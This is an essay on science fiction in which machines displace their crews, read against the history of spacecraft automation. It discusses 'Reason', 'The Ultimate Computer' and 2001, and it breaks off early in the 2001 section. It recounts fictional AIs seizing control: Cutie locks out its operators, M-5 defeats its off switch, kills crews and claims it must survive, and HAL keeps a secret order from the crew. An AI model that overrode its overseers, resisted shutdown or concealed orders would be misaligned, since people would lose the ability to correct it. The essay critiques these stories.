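# Fiction in which a computer takes over a mission and leaves its crew as backups

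## The human as backup: the dispute behind the stories

Since the 1940s, writers and film-makers have told stories in which a machine takes charge of a ship, a station or a weapon, and the people posted there are left surplus or kept in reserve for emergencies. Isaac Asimov published an early example in 1941, about a robot on a space station. Since 2009, the Canadian novelist Peter Watts has written about a crew that sleeps through most of its voyage and wakes only when the ship's computer needs help. Such stories are good evidence of what authors could make plausible and audiences could follow, but finding out what the public believes about machines takes surveys and experiments.

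Several of the stories date from 1968, the year before the first Moon landing. By then engineers and pilots had been arguing for more than a decade about how much of a real spacecraft's flight a machine should handle and what the person aboard was for.

### An autopilot and some terms

An ordinary autopilot works by feedback. It compares instrument readings with the course the pilot has set and moves the controls to correct any difference. The historian David Mindell (2006), in *Human and Robotic Exploration*, points out that engineers in the first half of the twentieth century came to see human operators the same way, as people who sense and correct errors. Once they described the pilot like that, a machine could plausibly do the pilot's job.

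In *supervisory control*, a machine does the work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. A pilot does this when dialing in an altitude, watching the aircraft climb to it and stepping in when something looks wrong. A person in a *backup role* does nothing in normal operation and acts only if the automatic system fails or signals for help. In practice the two roles overlap, since a supervisor with no goals left to set is more or less a backup who is still watching the machine.

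The button that disconnects the autopilot is an *override*, which lets a person take back control. Computers can also override pilots. On some airliners, they limit how far the nose can rise, however hard the pilot pulls on the stick. *Human in the loop* is stricter than supervision because the machine cannot complete a given action without a person's decision. For example, an autopilot might be able to propose a descent but not begin it until the pilot pressed a key.

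*Redundancy* in engineering means keeping a spare part or person in case another fails, as airliners do with autopilots. In employment it means no longer being needed, as happened to airline flight engineers when computers took over monitoring the engines. A crew held in reserve can be redundant in both senses at once, and much of the stories' unease comes from that.

### "Spam in a can"

In the United States, the dispute began with missiles. Mindell describes how the Air Force's Atlas missile project of the 1950s raised the standing of systems engineers, a new group whose weapons had no pilots. Test pilots formed their own professional society in 1955 and spent the next few years worrying about their place. One contributor to its proceedings complained of a concentrated effort "to design man out of the cockpit". Another thought the intercontinental missile was a passing phase that would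 end once people could fly the rockets themselves.

Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, brought the two groups together. Its capsule was fully automatic and flew empty before it carried people. According to Sky at Night Magazine's *Who were America's first astronauts?*, Air Force pilots such as Chuck Yeager mocked the astronauts as "spam in a can", after the tinned meat. But *Project Astronaut?*, part of NASA's official history of Mercury, records that most members of the Space Task Group, which ran the project, believed from the beginning that the astronauts would have to do some piloting. The National Space Society's *Book Review* of Mindell's later book on Apollo describes early candidates contending with their peers' derision and their own doubts about how much flying they would do.

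The Soviet Union's first crewed craft, Vostok, started from the same premise. Valentina Ponomareva, who had trained as a cosmonaut, writes in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration* (1998) that both countries gave priority to automatic control and kept manual control for emergencies, because nobody yet knew how a person would function in orbit. She attributes the later difference between the two designs to weight. Soviet rockets could lift a craft of 4.5 tons, which left room to duplicate nearly every vital system. Mercury weighed 1.3 to 1.8 tons and had no such room, so its designers used the astronaut as the backup. If she is right, this is why American astronauts got their controls. They had to use them, because the guidance systems failed often on the early flights.

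Mercury astronauts had more manual control than Vostok cosmonauts. Vostok's instrument panel had 4 switches and 35 indicators, while Mercury's had 56 switches and 76 indicators. An astronaut could override the automatic system to separate from the booster, trigger the rescue system or release a parachute. A cosmonaut had only two manual functions, both for emergencies. He could turn the craft to the correct orientation and fire the rocket that would bring it down.

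### The cosmonaut as a weak link

Those counts come from historian Slava Gerovitch's essay *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, which NASA's History Division published alongside Mindell's in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), edited by Dick and Launius. Gerovitch found that most of Vostok's designers regarded the cosmonaut as a weak link, a possible source of errors. Konstantin Feoktistov, a leading designer, told the cosmonauts that automatic systems would do all the work to rule out accidental mistakes.

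For Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, the engineers put a digital lock on the manual orientation system in case he became mentally unstable in orbit. They argued over whether to give him the combination or radio it up in an emergency, and settled on leaving it in a sealed envelope in the cabin. Two people separately told him the combination before launch anyway.

Gerovitch thinks the real puzzle is why Vostok had manual controls at all. Feoktistov had won approval for the craft by presenting it as one that could double as an automatic spy satellite, so the designers started with the automatic system and then looked for things a cosmonaut might do. Manual control provided a fallback and a wider choice of when to descend, but its most important purpose was to reassure the cosmonaut. Boris Raushenbakh, whose department designed the control system, said that the cosmonaut had to be convinced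 he could save himself if everything else failed.

Gerovitch's evidence complicates the account of rocket men against airmen, which Ponomareva partly adopts. She argues that Soviet spacecraft grew out of artillery and American ones out of aviation, with its trust in the pilot. But Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had started out building gliders, and when his bureau debated lunar exploration in 1963, an aircraft designer argued for automatic craft and a rocket designer for piloted ones. The argument from weight is also weaker than it looks, because designers with spare weight capacity could have used it for better manual controls. The American Gemini capsule, which followed Mercury, weighed less than Vostok and was far more capable.

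On Voskhod 2, in March 1965, the automatic attitude system shut down before the descent, and the commander, Pavel Beliaev, had to orient the spacecraft by hand. The designers had moved the sight and the hand controller to the left of his seat to make room for other equipment, so he had to lie across both seats to use them while his crewmate, Alexei Leonov, held him down by the torso. They overshot their landing site and spent two nights in a snowbound forest.

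In August 1974, Soyuz 15's automatic docking system misjudged the distance to a space station and accelerated when it should have braked. A second automatic attempt ended in another dangerous flyby. Engineers said the cosmonauts should have spotted the fault at once and taken over. Training officials replied that nobody had trained the crew for that failure. The two men received official reprimands and never flew again. Gerovitch argues that the design had kept them in "cold reserve", watching passively, and that they were then blamed for being slow. Ponomareva argues more generally that a cosmonaut who only monitors loses the skill to step in, which researchers now call the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

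Gerovitch also argues that "human versus machine" misdescribes the dispute. Soviet crews needed permission from the ground for any critical action. In October 1969, when the automatic approach system on Soyuz 8 failed about 1,000 metres from another craft, the crew asked to fly the approach by hand. While they waited for an answer, the two ships drifted some 3,000 metres apart. The people behind the automatic system were the engineers who had designed it and the controllers who decided when anyone could switch it off. Gerovitch's argument seems right, and it also applies to fiction, where a computer in command is very often exercising someone else's authority.

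### What the computer still did on Apollo

Before he became an astronaut, Neil Armstrong worked on simulations meant to show that a pilot could steer a Saturn rocket from liftoff. He and his co-authors warned that a pilot who only rode along could be "very expensive cargo". They lost the argument, and according to Mindell, automatic systems flew the launch, the route to the Moon, the entry into lunar orbit and the return. The astronauts shared control of docking and the lunar landing.

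In *Digital Apollo*, Mindell writes that on all six moon landings the commander took control from the computer and landed with a hand on the stick. This is true, but the control was only partly manual. *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (Ragsdale, 2019) describes the sequence of computer programs used in the descent. The first slowed the lander from orbital speed. The next guided it towards a point 100 feet above the landing site, though the commander could shift the target by tilting the joystick. For the final descent, the crew could choose Program 65, which was fully automatic, Program 67, which was fully manual, or Program 66, which was in between. Every crew landed using Program 66, usually switching to it at around 500 feet, before Program 65 would have begun.

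Under Program 66 the commander tilted the craft to control its movement forwards and sideways. The computer still did the following:

- It ran the engine's throttle. The commander clicked a switch to change the rate of descent by one foot per second, and the program adjusted the thrust to match.
- It turned the stick's movements into thruster firings, and held the craft's attitude steady when the commander let go.
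- It worked out position and speed from gyroscopes, accelerometers and radar, and fed the cockpit displays.

So the joystick sent commands to a program, which steered the lander. Program 67 was the only one that would have given the pilot the throttle as well, but NASA dropped it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that the workload was too high. After choosing Program 66, a commander could not go back to the automatic landing.

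The pilots almost certainly needed to take over on Apollo 11. The computer's estimate of its position was off by about four miles, the lander was heading for a steep crater ringed with boulders the size of cars, and Ragsdale thinks a fully automatic landing would probably have crashed. The case for necessity is weaker for the other five landings, none of which had such a large navigation error. Another reason for manual control, according to Mindell, is that it let NASA and the public see the flights as a human achievement.

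The Apollo 11 alarms show how that story formed. During the descent the computer repeatedly signalled that it was overloaded. American Scientist's *Moonshot Computing* (2019) traces the overload to a radar sending spurious pulses, and explains that the software responded by clearing its jobs and restarting the most critical ones within milliseconds. Ragsdale says the automatic guidance was unaffected. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which built the computer, blamed the crew for leaving a piece of equipment switched on. NASA presented the episode as a skilled pilot's victory over fallible automation. The pilot did outdo the automation in avoiding the crater, but the software handled the alarms.

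### The same worry on the ground

Many people who watched these flights knew a version of the problem from work. Mindell mentions the numerically controlled machine tools of the 1950s, which followed coded instructions instead of a machinist's hand. Some people expected them to eliminate skilled machinists, but the skills shifted towards numbers and computers instead, which favoured some workers over others. Ponomareva describes how automatic control spread through all kinds of technology in the 1960s, along with the belief that automating a process meant replacing the person completely. Factory workers had complained that assembly lines turned them into automatons, and Gerovitch quotes cosmonauts who similarly objected that strict rules made them "work like an automaton". Familiarity with these disputes is probably part of why a story about a displaced starship captain needed so little explaining.

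### Four questions, seven works

The spaceflight dispute suggests four questions to put to each story.

1. Who gave the machine control? Usually some institution did. It may also have given a *hidden order*, an instruction to the machine that it conceals from the crew.
2. On what ground does the machine claim authority? Feoktistov's ground was human error. A fictional machine can speak for itself, and may appeal to its own reliability, to the importance of the mission or to something stranger.
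3. What is left for the crew? It might be four switches, or a share in the landing, or nothing.
4. How does control return, if it does? Gagarin had an envelope and the Soyuz 8 crew had to ask. Having an override does not settle the matter, either: on the Space Shuttle's third flight, Ragsdale notes, switching to manual control about 125 feet above the runway set off a severe oscillation.

Seven works allow a fair comparison on these points: Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Stanisław Lem's story "The Inquest" (1968), the films *WarGames* (1983) and *WALL-E* (2008), and Watts's Sunflower stories (2009 onward). Each has a defined mission or post, people assigned to it, and a machine that displaces them. Most fiction about robot uprisings is excluded because the machines turn on humanity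 at large, and no particular person has a job to lose or get back. The seven were chosen to fit the questions, so they cannot show how common such stories are, and six of them are in English.

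## "Reason" (1941): a robot bars its operators from the control room

Isaac Asimov's "Reason", the oldest of the seven stories, appeared in the April 1941 issue of Astounding, an American science fiction magazine, twenty years before Gagarin's flight. It takes place on Solar Station #5, a structure a mile across that collects the Sun's energy and beams it to Earth and other planets. People ran such stations at first, but heat, radiation and electron storms made the work hard, so robots took over the labour, leaving two human executives on each station. The robot QT-1, or "Cutie", is meant to replace those two as well. If it can run the station alone, people will only need to return to bring spare parts.

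The two executives, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, put Cutie together from parts shipped to the station. When the story opens, the robot is a week old and doubts their account of where it came from.

### How Cutie finds its Master

Powell shows Cutie the stars through a window and explains that the station feeds energy to worlds where billions of people live. Cutie sees a black material with gleaming dots on it and finds Powell's version too complicated to believe. It spends two days thinking and comes back with an argument:

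1. It exists, because it thinks. Powell groans at having to deal with "a robot Descartes", after the French philosopher who started from the same certainty.
2. The men cannot have made it. They are soft, they run on food and they regularly fall unconscious, while Cutie is metal, absorbs electricity directly and never sleeps. No being can create another superior to itself.
3. Its creator must therefore be more powerful than it is. The only candidate is the energy converter, the machine that everyone on the station serves. Cutie calls it the Master.
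4. The Master made humans first, because they were easiest, then the simpler robots, and finally Cutie to take the last humans' place.

In the fourth step, Cutie accepts Powell's account of who did the station's work and when, but reverses Powell's explanation for it.

Cutie's reasoning depends on the principle that nothing can create its superior. Cutie calls this self-evident and never tests it, which is odd for a robot that claims to accept nothing on authority. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a UNC Charlotte teaching page, uses the story to introduce the two positions. Cutie is the rationalist, deducing truths from unquestioned assumptions, and the men are the empiricists, who rely on observation.

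The men cannot persuade Cutie with evidence. They point out that some of the dots become disks in a telescope, and Cutie replies that the magnification is there to help aim the beams. They build a simple robot in front of Cutie, and it says they have only assembled parts that the Master created. When they tell it to read the station's library, it says it already has, and that it believes the Master supplied the books because human minds need to be given an explanation. When Donovan asks what the beams are for, Cutie says that the Master's purposes are not to be probed. Powell concludes that logic can prove anything for someone who picks the right postulates, and that nothing will change Cutie's.

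### "You two have lost your function"

Cutie converts the other robots. Donovan goes down to the engine room and finds them kneeling before the machinery. One tells him that "there is no Master but the Master" and that Cutie is his prophet, an echo of the Muslim profession of faith. Donovan orders them back to work, and when they don't obey, he spits on the equipment. Cutie then bars both men from the control room and the engine room, and two robots carry Donovan upstairs.

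Later Cutie comes and kindly explains that the men existed only to tend the Master, a privilege that now belongs to Cutie. It says it feels a sort of affection for them and will give them food, clothing and shelter for as long as they last, provided they stay out of the two rooms. Donovan yells, "He's pensioning us off, Greg!"

He is about right. The men are redundant only in the employment sense, because they can't reach the controls as a backup would need to. They have no override either. Powell had earlier threatened to dismantle Cutie, but when Donovan suggests nitric acid in its joints, Powell points out that Cutie would never let them get close. An off switch appears only near the end, when Powell proposes fitting new QT robots with timed ones. Each robot would spend a week learning the cult from Cutie, shut down, and restart on another station.

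### The storm

The lock-out is dangerous because an electron storm is heading straight across the Earth beam. An error of a hundredth of a millisecond of arc (about three billionths of a degree) would send the beam out of focus and burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. Powell expects Cutie to lose control of the beam, and expects that he and Donovan will go to prison if that happens. The storm arrives early, and the two men watch through a window for hours, knowing they could not see a fatal error if it happened.

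Afterwards Cutie brings Powell the day's readings, apparently to cheer him up. They show that Cutie kept the beam on the receiving station to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond of arc. An error a hundred times larger would have caused a disaster. When Powell mentions the receiving station, Cutie doesn't know what he means and says it merely kept the dials at equilibrium, as the Master wished.

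Donovan still objects to trusting the station to a robot that doesn't believe in Earth. Powell asks whether Cutie can handle the station, and Donovan admits that it can. "Then what's the difference what he believes!" says Powell. They leave Cutie in charge. When their replacement, Franz Muller, arrives and asks about the new robot, Powell tells him he won't have to bother much with the controls, but doesn't explain further.

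### Why it can end as a joke

Nobody gets hurt in "Reason", whereas HAL 9000 in *2001* kills most of its crew. The takeover also gives the station's owners what they wanted, since they built Cutie to run the station without people and it shows it can do so, though early and without permission. Powell and Donovan were due to go home within days, so the main harm to them is humiliation.

The reader also knows that Earth exists, and so can enjoy Cutie's sermons without being troubled by them. But Asimov makes the joke less comfortable at times. Donovan asks in a hushed voice whether Cutie might be right. After the storm, before he has seen the readings, Powell wishes he really were an inferior being with a made-to-order memory, since then none of it would matter. The last joke is on Muller, a "proud Prussian". The podcaster Joel McKinnon, in *Asimov and Reason*, found this mean-spirited until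 he remembered that the story dates from 1941.

The story is comic, but it contains a serious argument that performance alone can justify a machine's authority. Powell says Cutie follows dials, instruments and graphs, and that he and Donovan never followed anything else. Pilots rely on ordinary autopilots, which have no information about Earth either. Choosing a controller that holds the beam less steadily because its astronomy is correct would put many people at risk for a principle. Powell is right as far as the storm goes. His own true beliefs would not have steadied the beam, and he has never seen a storm handled so well.

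### What one storm leaves open

A single success is weak evidence, since a robot that lost the beam in one storm out of three would still pass one test two times in three. But luck seldom produces precision like Cutie's, so this result is decent evidence that the robot can handle similar storms.

A harder problem would arise if level dials no longer meant a safe beam. An instrument might drift, or people on Earth might move the receiving station or ask for the beam to be shut off. An operator who knew what the dials were for could see that keeping them level was now a mistake, but Cutie probably could not. It has already dismissed the extra stars in the telescope as an optical illusion and the library as stories for lesser minds, and it would presumably dismiss a radio message from Earth too.

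Powell and Donovan knew why they were following the dials, which Powell leaves out when he says that dials are all anyone ever followed. Pilots can rely on an autopilot that has no understanding of the flight because they know the destination and can disconnect the machine if it heads somewhere else. On Solar Station #5, the people who know about Earth cannot get into the control room. Powell's plan to train more robots in the cult would spread this problem to every station.

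### Do the Three Laws explain it?

Many readers would answer that Cutie was never really dangerous, because Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. If rules like these govern Cutie whatever it believes, there is more reason to trust it than one night of good performance.

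The 1941 story contains no such laws. According to Vanderbilt University Libraries' *Runaround*, Asimov first expressed them in print in his story of that name, in March 1942. The Astounding text says only that the designers excluded any brain pattern that might lead to anger or hate, and that the robots are "guaranteed to be subordinate". Powell replies that they are subordinate to their Master.

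Asimov added the Laws to "Reason" when he collected it in *I, Robot* (1950), the version McKinnon reads on his podcast. In it, Donovan protests that the robots are breaking the Second Law, and Powell argues in a new speech after the storm that protecting humans comes before obeying them. A steady beam protects humans, he says, and Cutie is sure it can hold the beam steadier than the men can, so it has to keep them out, "whether he knows it or not". The LitCharts study guide to *I, Robot* accepts this explanation of Cutie's conduct.

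Some of the text fits the reading that Cutie refuses only orders that might endanger people. Cutie is gentle with the men throughout, and even after announcing that it serves only the Master, it takes a set of graphs away for filing when Powell tells it to.

Other details fit badly:

- The robots in the engine room refuse an order to strip and clean a piece of equipment. It is hard to see whom that refusal protects.
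- Cutie believes that the departing men are going to their "dissolution". It is sorry, and lets them go, though the First Law forbids standing by while humans come to harm.
- The simple robots side with Cutie too. For the Laws to explain this, they would also have had to work out that disobeying the men would keep people on Earth safe.

The biggest difficulty with Powell's explanation is that Cutie does not believe there is anyone on Earth to protect. Some part of its brain would have to know about Earth while the rest denied it, and such hidden knowledge could explain almost anything a robot did. In both versions, robot brains come with built-in paths that amount to a "pre-natal education", so a simpler explanation is that one of these might just make Cutie keep the dials level. That would explain its behavior during the storm, but it would not protect Earth if the dials were wrong.

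In the 1950 version, Powell knows the Laws from the first page, but he still expects Cutie to burn part of the Earth. He finds the reassuring explanation only after he has seen the readings.

### "The Prophet"

On 1 January 1967 BBC2 showed a television version called "The Prophet" in its science fiction series *Out of the Unknown*. It was one of six Asimov adaptations in the series, according to Mark Bould's *Out of the Unknown*. The BBC's listing credits the script to Robert Muller and includes several characters who are not in the magazine story. Powell and Donovan have female relatives, probably wives, and an interviewer appears alongside Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist with 60 years' experience. Calvin and a reporter also link the stories in *I, Robot*.

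*Out of the Unknown*, a British Film Institute feature on the series, counts the episode among the more humorous ones, in which even soulless robots develop a religion. The music seems to have been less lighthearted. The composer Delia Derbyshire made the robots' song of praise from backwards chanting, and recalled it as the climax of the play. WikiDelia's *Ziwzih Ziwzih OO-OO-OO*, a page about the piece on a wiki devoted to her work, includes a description of it as her most terrifying moment.

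The BBC no longer has the episode, according to theLogBook's *Out Of The Unknown*, though the robot costumes reappeared in *Doctor Who*. WikiDelia's *The Prophet* lists only a few black-and-white photographs and the hymn as surviving, so it is hard to tell whether viewers heard Powell's reasons for leaving Cutie in charge.

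## "The Ultimate Computer" (1968): Star Trek tests a ship without a crew

In "The Ultimate Computer", an episode of the American television series *Star Trek*, Starfleet lets a computer take command of a ship, whereas Cutie took over Solar Station #5 without anyone's permission. Starfleet runs the series' exploration ships and wants to know whether a computer can command one. It chooses Captain James Kirk's ship, the *Enterprise*, for the trial. The episode aired on 8 March 1968, and D.C. Fontana wrote the script from a story by Laurence Wolfe.

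The computer is called M-5. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, also designed the ship's existing computers. Starfleet removes all but 20 of the ship's crew of about 430. Commodore Robert Wesley, who will lead the opposing side in a war game, tells Kirk he has a great job because he only has to sit back and let the machine work.

### From supervisor to spectator

At first Kirk has supervisory control. According to TV Tropes, a switch on his chair returns the ship to manual control. *Episode Review of Star Trek* (2008), on the University of Maryland's astronomy site, recounts that he insists on turning M-5's control off between tests and that Daystrom chides him for it.

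M-5 then takes the ship into orbit around a planet and recommends a landing party. Kirk draws up his own list for comparison. M-5 picks a junior geologist over the chief geologist because the junior has experience outside Starfleet, which seems sensible. Its decision to leave out Kirk and the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, as "non-essential personnel" is more debatable. The Maryland review suggests that two people with so much general experience might notice things the specialists would miss.

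Next, two Starfleet ships stage a surprise mock attack. M-5 carries out each action before Kirk's officers can, so they are left describing the battle as it happens. M-5 wins, and Spock, the science officer, reports that the ship reacted faster than human control could have managed. Wesley sends his "compliments to the M-5 unit, and regards to Captain Dunsel", and Kirk walks off the bridge. Spock explains to McCoy that students at Starfleet Academy use "dunsel" for a part that serves no useful purpose.

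Calling Kirk a dunsel is a worse insult than calling him a backup, since a dunsel isn't even a spare. The show's writers seem to have invented the word. *Real Life in Star Trek, The Ultimate Computer* (2021), part of a blog series on what the episodes imply about everyday life, reports that a search found no earlier use in this sense.

### The override stops working

M-5 has meanwhile been shutting off power to empty decks and drawing more for itself. Daystrom says this is normal. M-5 then encounters the *Woden*, an old ore freighter with no crew. It identifies the ship, changes course towards it and destroys it with torpedoes. Kirk tries to disengage the computer and can't.

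The crew try three more ways to stop it:

- Kirk walks up to the unit in the engineering section, and a force field throws him back.
- The chief engineer, Montgomery Scott, has an ensign cut the power supply. M-5 connects itself directly to the ship's engines with a beam, which kills the man.
- Spock and Scott break into the circuit that carries M-5's steering commands. M-5 has already rerouted its controls and left the old circuit live, so they have been working on a decoy.

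McCoy remarks that M-5 is a fantastic machine with no off switch. It does have one, but the switch works only until M-5 overrides it.

Four starships arrive for the scheduled war game. M-5 blocks communications, so Kirk can't warn them. It then fires at full power, killing 53 people on the *Lexington* and everyone on the *Excalibur*. Wesley, aboard the *Lexington*, holds Kirk responsible and asks Starfleet for permission to destroy the *Enterprise*.

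### What Daystrom copied into M-5

Daystrom explains that he imprinted M-5's circuits with human "engrams", patterns taken from a person's memory and thinking. He later admits that the engrams are his own.

Daystrom made his great discovery at 24 and has spent more than 25 years trying to match it. His M-1 to M-4 computers were not entirely successful. When he tries to talk M-5 out of the battle, he begins sensibly, telling it that killing breaks laws people have lived by for thousands of years. Then he rages about the colleagues who laughed at the "boy wonder" while they grew famous on his work. He tells the computer "You are great" and "I am great," and Spock has to knock him out.

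M-5 has the same need to justify itself. It calls itself the ultimate achievement in computer evolution and says it must therefore survive. According to *The Ultimate Computer (episode)*, Spock thinks its self-protection probably comes from the engrams. It makes sense that a copy of a man who can't bear another failure would treat disconnection as an attack.

The engrams don't explain why M-5 fires on a freighter it has correctly identified, or why it completes the first drill without causing harm but treats the second as a real war. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, an essay on the series' treatment of computers, blames both Daystrom's unstable emotions and the usual failings of computers, including reading their programming too literally. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the decoy circuit, since a literal-minded machine seems unlikely to think of one.

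### Kirk's argument and Wesley's decision

Kirk finally talks to M-5. He asks why it must survive, and it says that it will replace people in space and other dangerous work to keep them safe. He asks whether it must murder to survive. M-5 says it cannot murder, because murder is against "the laws of man and God". Kirk gets it to scan the *Excalibur*, where nobody is left alive, and asks what the penalty for murder is. M-5 answers that it is death. It shuts itself down and drops the ship's shields, leaving the *Enterprise* open to attack.

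M-5 believes that it exists to protect people and that murderers must die, and Kirk shows it that it has failed to protect people and is itself a murderer. This works only because M-5 shares Daystrom's morals, as TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis* points out. A computer that did not object to murder would have kept firing. The engrams that made M-5 dangerous therefore also gave Kirk the only override that worked. He had already argued three other computers to destruction in the series, and Torie Atkinson, in Myers and Atkinson's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010), reasonably asks why nobody tried talking to M-5 before it attacked the fleet.

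The *Enterprise* is still in danger after M-5 shuts down. Wesley has permission to destroy it, and Kirk has no working radio. Scott can raise the shields, but Kirk orders him to leave them down and hopes that Wesley will hold his fire. Wesley suspects a trap but calls off the attack. Afterwards Spock says that a helpless-looking ship is exactly the trap M-5 should have set. Kirk replies that he wasn't sure, but he knew Wesley and "gambled on his humanity". McCoy concludes that compassion is the one thing no machine ever had.

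Wesley's decision is the best evidence in the plot for keeping people in command, because he had good tactical reasons to fire and didn't. But Kirk also says that any other commander would have followed orders and destroyed them. If so, the crew survived because Kirk happened to know Wesley, which is weak support for human commanders in general. Wesley had also made a serious mistake when he blamed Kirk despite knowing that a computer was running the *Enterprise*, and the Maryland review finds this odd. McCoy's remark about compassion looks hasty, because a machine has just condemned itself to death for killing people, and remorse is close to compassion, though not quite the same.

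### Unsafe, or unwanted?

The episode presents two objections to M-5. The first is that it is unsafe, as the deaths of the *Excalibur*'s crew show. A better computer would answer that objection but not the second, which is that people should command ships even if a computer could do it safely.

Spock makes the second objection just after M-5 wins the surprise drill, before it has hurt anyone. When Kirk tries to be gracious about the result, Spock replies, "Practical, Captain? Perhaps. But not desirable." He considers computers excellent servants but has no wish to serve under them, and he says a starship also runs on loyalty to one man. The objection is stronger coming from Spock because he admires Daystrom's work more than anyone else on the ship does, so it can't be put down to a dislike of machines.

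Each of the two objections comes, more or less, from a different writer. Wolfe was a mathematician fascinated by computers, and his script focused on Daystrom and M-5, barely including the regular crew. The producer, John Meredyth Lucas, bought it because he could shoot it quickly and cheaply on the existing sets. Fontana then rewrote it around Kirk's fear of being replaced. Eruditorum Press' *Die Maschinenmensch* argues that the two stories probably didn't belong in the same script. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek* places Fontana's influence mostly in the first half, before the familiar plot of a computer running amok takes over.

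Popular concern about machines taking jobs surged in 1962, according to Gregory Woirol's *The Technological Unemployment and Structural Unemployment Debates*, quoted on the m0vie blog. That year Donald Michael's pamphlet *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* forecast that within twenty years computers would do all the work, leaving jobs only for the technicians who kept them running. By 1968, according to Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *"The Ultimate Computer" went online 58 years ago* (2026), American car plants were bringing in machines run by room-sized computers. In the episode, McCoy tells Kirk that everyone is sorry for the other guy who loses his job to a machine, but that it feels different when the job is your own.

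### Does the disaster settle the argument?

Kirk tries to keep the two objections apart. He senses that M-5 is dangerous, but he asks McCoy whether he himself is just afraid of losing his job to it. Once M-5 starts killing people, he no longer needs an answer. Eugene Myers, Atkinson's co-author, complains that viewers are just waiting for M-5 to fail and prove the captain right. Doux Reviews (2011) similarly objects that accepting the computer is never much of a temptation.

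Atkinson is more generous, arguing that Kirk's selfish worry made him look harder at M-5 than its admirers did, and that his instinct was sound. People with something to lose do sometimes spot faults that enthusiasts miss. But they also object to machines that work well, and Kirk would presumably have felt just as uneasy about a safe M-5.

So the disaster lets the episode avoid the question of whether a computer should be in charge even if it works. "Reason" addresses that question more directly, because Cutie succeeds and Powell still has to decide whether to leave it in charge. The episode would test Spock's view properly if M-5 passed its trials and Kirk still had to argue for his job.

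Spock's objection about loyalty to a captain is weak against Daystrom's full plan, because Daystrom wants ships with no crew, so nobody would have to serve under a computer. It works better against the test, in which M-5 is in charge of a ship with 20 people aboard. Anyone opposing the full plan has to explain why people should be in space at all.

Kirk says there are things men must do to remain men. Over a drink with McCoy, he also quotes John Masefield's poem about a tall ship and a star to steer by. Daystrom argues that with M-5 in charge, people would no longer have to die in space, which is a stronger reply than either man admits. The m0vie blog says the series cannot answer this charge, given how readily it kills off crew members to raise the tension. Kirk could have replied that his crew chose the risk, and that people may reasonably accept danger for work they value, but he never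 does. According to *Real Life in Star Trek, The Ultimate Computer*, James Blish's prose version of the episode gives Kirk more to say about the value of having people explore.

A better case for human command rests on responsibility. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computers in science fiction, finds that writers were less concerned with stating fears than with reminding readers that people are ultimately responsible for decisions. Lewis Mumford, a critic of modern technology, went further in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), which the m0vie blog also quotes. He argued that authoritarian systems had always been weakened by their dependence on people, who sometimes disobeyed and had their own purposes, and that automation was removing this weakness.

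If Mumford is right, a human commander is worth having partly because he may refuse an order. A more reliable computer would not help, since even a perfectly reliable one would carry out a bad order. Wesley's decision fits this argument better than it fits McCoy's remark about compassion, because Starfleet had cleared him to destroy the *Enterprise* and he chose not to. Disobedience can also be dangerous, since hundreds of people died when M-5 ignored its orders.

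The episode doesn't explore the question of responsibility very far. Starfleet put a computer in charge of a fully armed ship when, as *Episode Review of Star Trek* notes, there is no sign it had ever commanded one outside simulations. But the consequences fall on Daystrom, whom McCoy sends to a rehabilitation centre. According to Memory Alpha, a *Star Trek* encyclopedia, an admiral in a draft script for a later series also blames Daystrom, attributing the failure to the fact that he worked almost alone.

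### M-5 and current AI

The Maryland review includes comments on generative AI, added after a repeat viewing of the episode in September 2025. They distinguish the worry about people losing their jobs from the worry about how much authority to give machines. They also compare Daystrom's engrams, which gave M-5 one man's problems, with training data, which gives a language model the errors and biases of everything it learns from.

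The comparison works well for the source of the fault. In both cases the designers copy human material instead of writing out every rule, so they can't easily list in advance what else they have copied. The review is less convincing when it likens M-5's attack to a chatbot making things up. M-5's mistake was in deciding what to do about the ships, since it knew what the *Woden* was and had correctly identified the *Excalibur* and the *Lexington* in the first drill.

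M-5 can also explain its decisions, which is an advantage over many current systems. When Daystrom asks it to explain its choice of landing party, it gives reasons that Kirk can check against the personnel files. *Real Life in Star Trek, The Ultimate Computer* contrasts this with machine learning, where the basis for a decision is often opaque.

Starfleet tells Kirk that a computer will be taking over his ship. The review's most useful addition is that an AI can also gain authority without anyone formally handing it over. The review argues that refusing to let an AI give orders would not be enough, because people already use these systems to find information and revise their work, and a wrong answer can influence what they do without an order.

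## "2001: A Space Odyssey" (1968): the crew as caretakers of a ship that runs itself

Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in April 1968, less than a month after "The Ultimate Computer" aired. The film's computer, HAL 9000, runs nearly everything aboard the spaceship *Discovery*. HAL has a perfect record and nobody aboard minds this arrangement, whereas Kirk distrusted the experimental M-5 from the start.

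Kubrick developed the story with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel *2001* (1968) tells it with some large differences. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *2001*, Clarke finished the book two years before the film came out, but Kubrick held it back until the film had been showing for three months. The novel explains why the computer, HAL, kills people and the film mostly doesn't, so the first audiences had to work it out for themselves.

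In both versions, people have dug up a black slab that aliens buried on the Moon millions of years ago, and it has sent a signal towards the outer planets. *Discovery* is following the signal to Jupiter in the film, and to Saturn in the novel, to find out what is there. Three scientists will hibernate until the ship arrives. The two astronauts who stay awake, David Bowman and Frank Poole, think they are on an ordinary voyage of exploration. HAL knows the real purpose and has a secret order not to tell them.

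### What the two men do all day

In chapter 16 of the novel, Bowman and Poole joke that they are "caretakers or janitors" on a ship that could run itself. Clarke adds that they would have been indignant to learn how true the joke was. HAL monitors the oxygen, temperature, radiation and hull, makes the course corrections, and keeps the hibernating crew members alive. For most of the voyage nobody needs to steer, since gravity fixes the ship's path.

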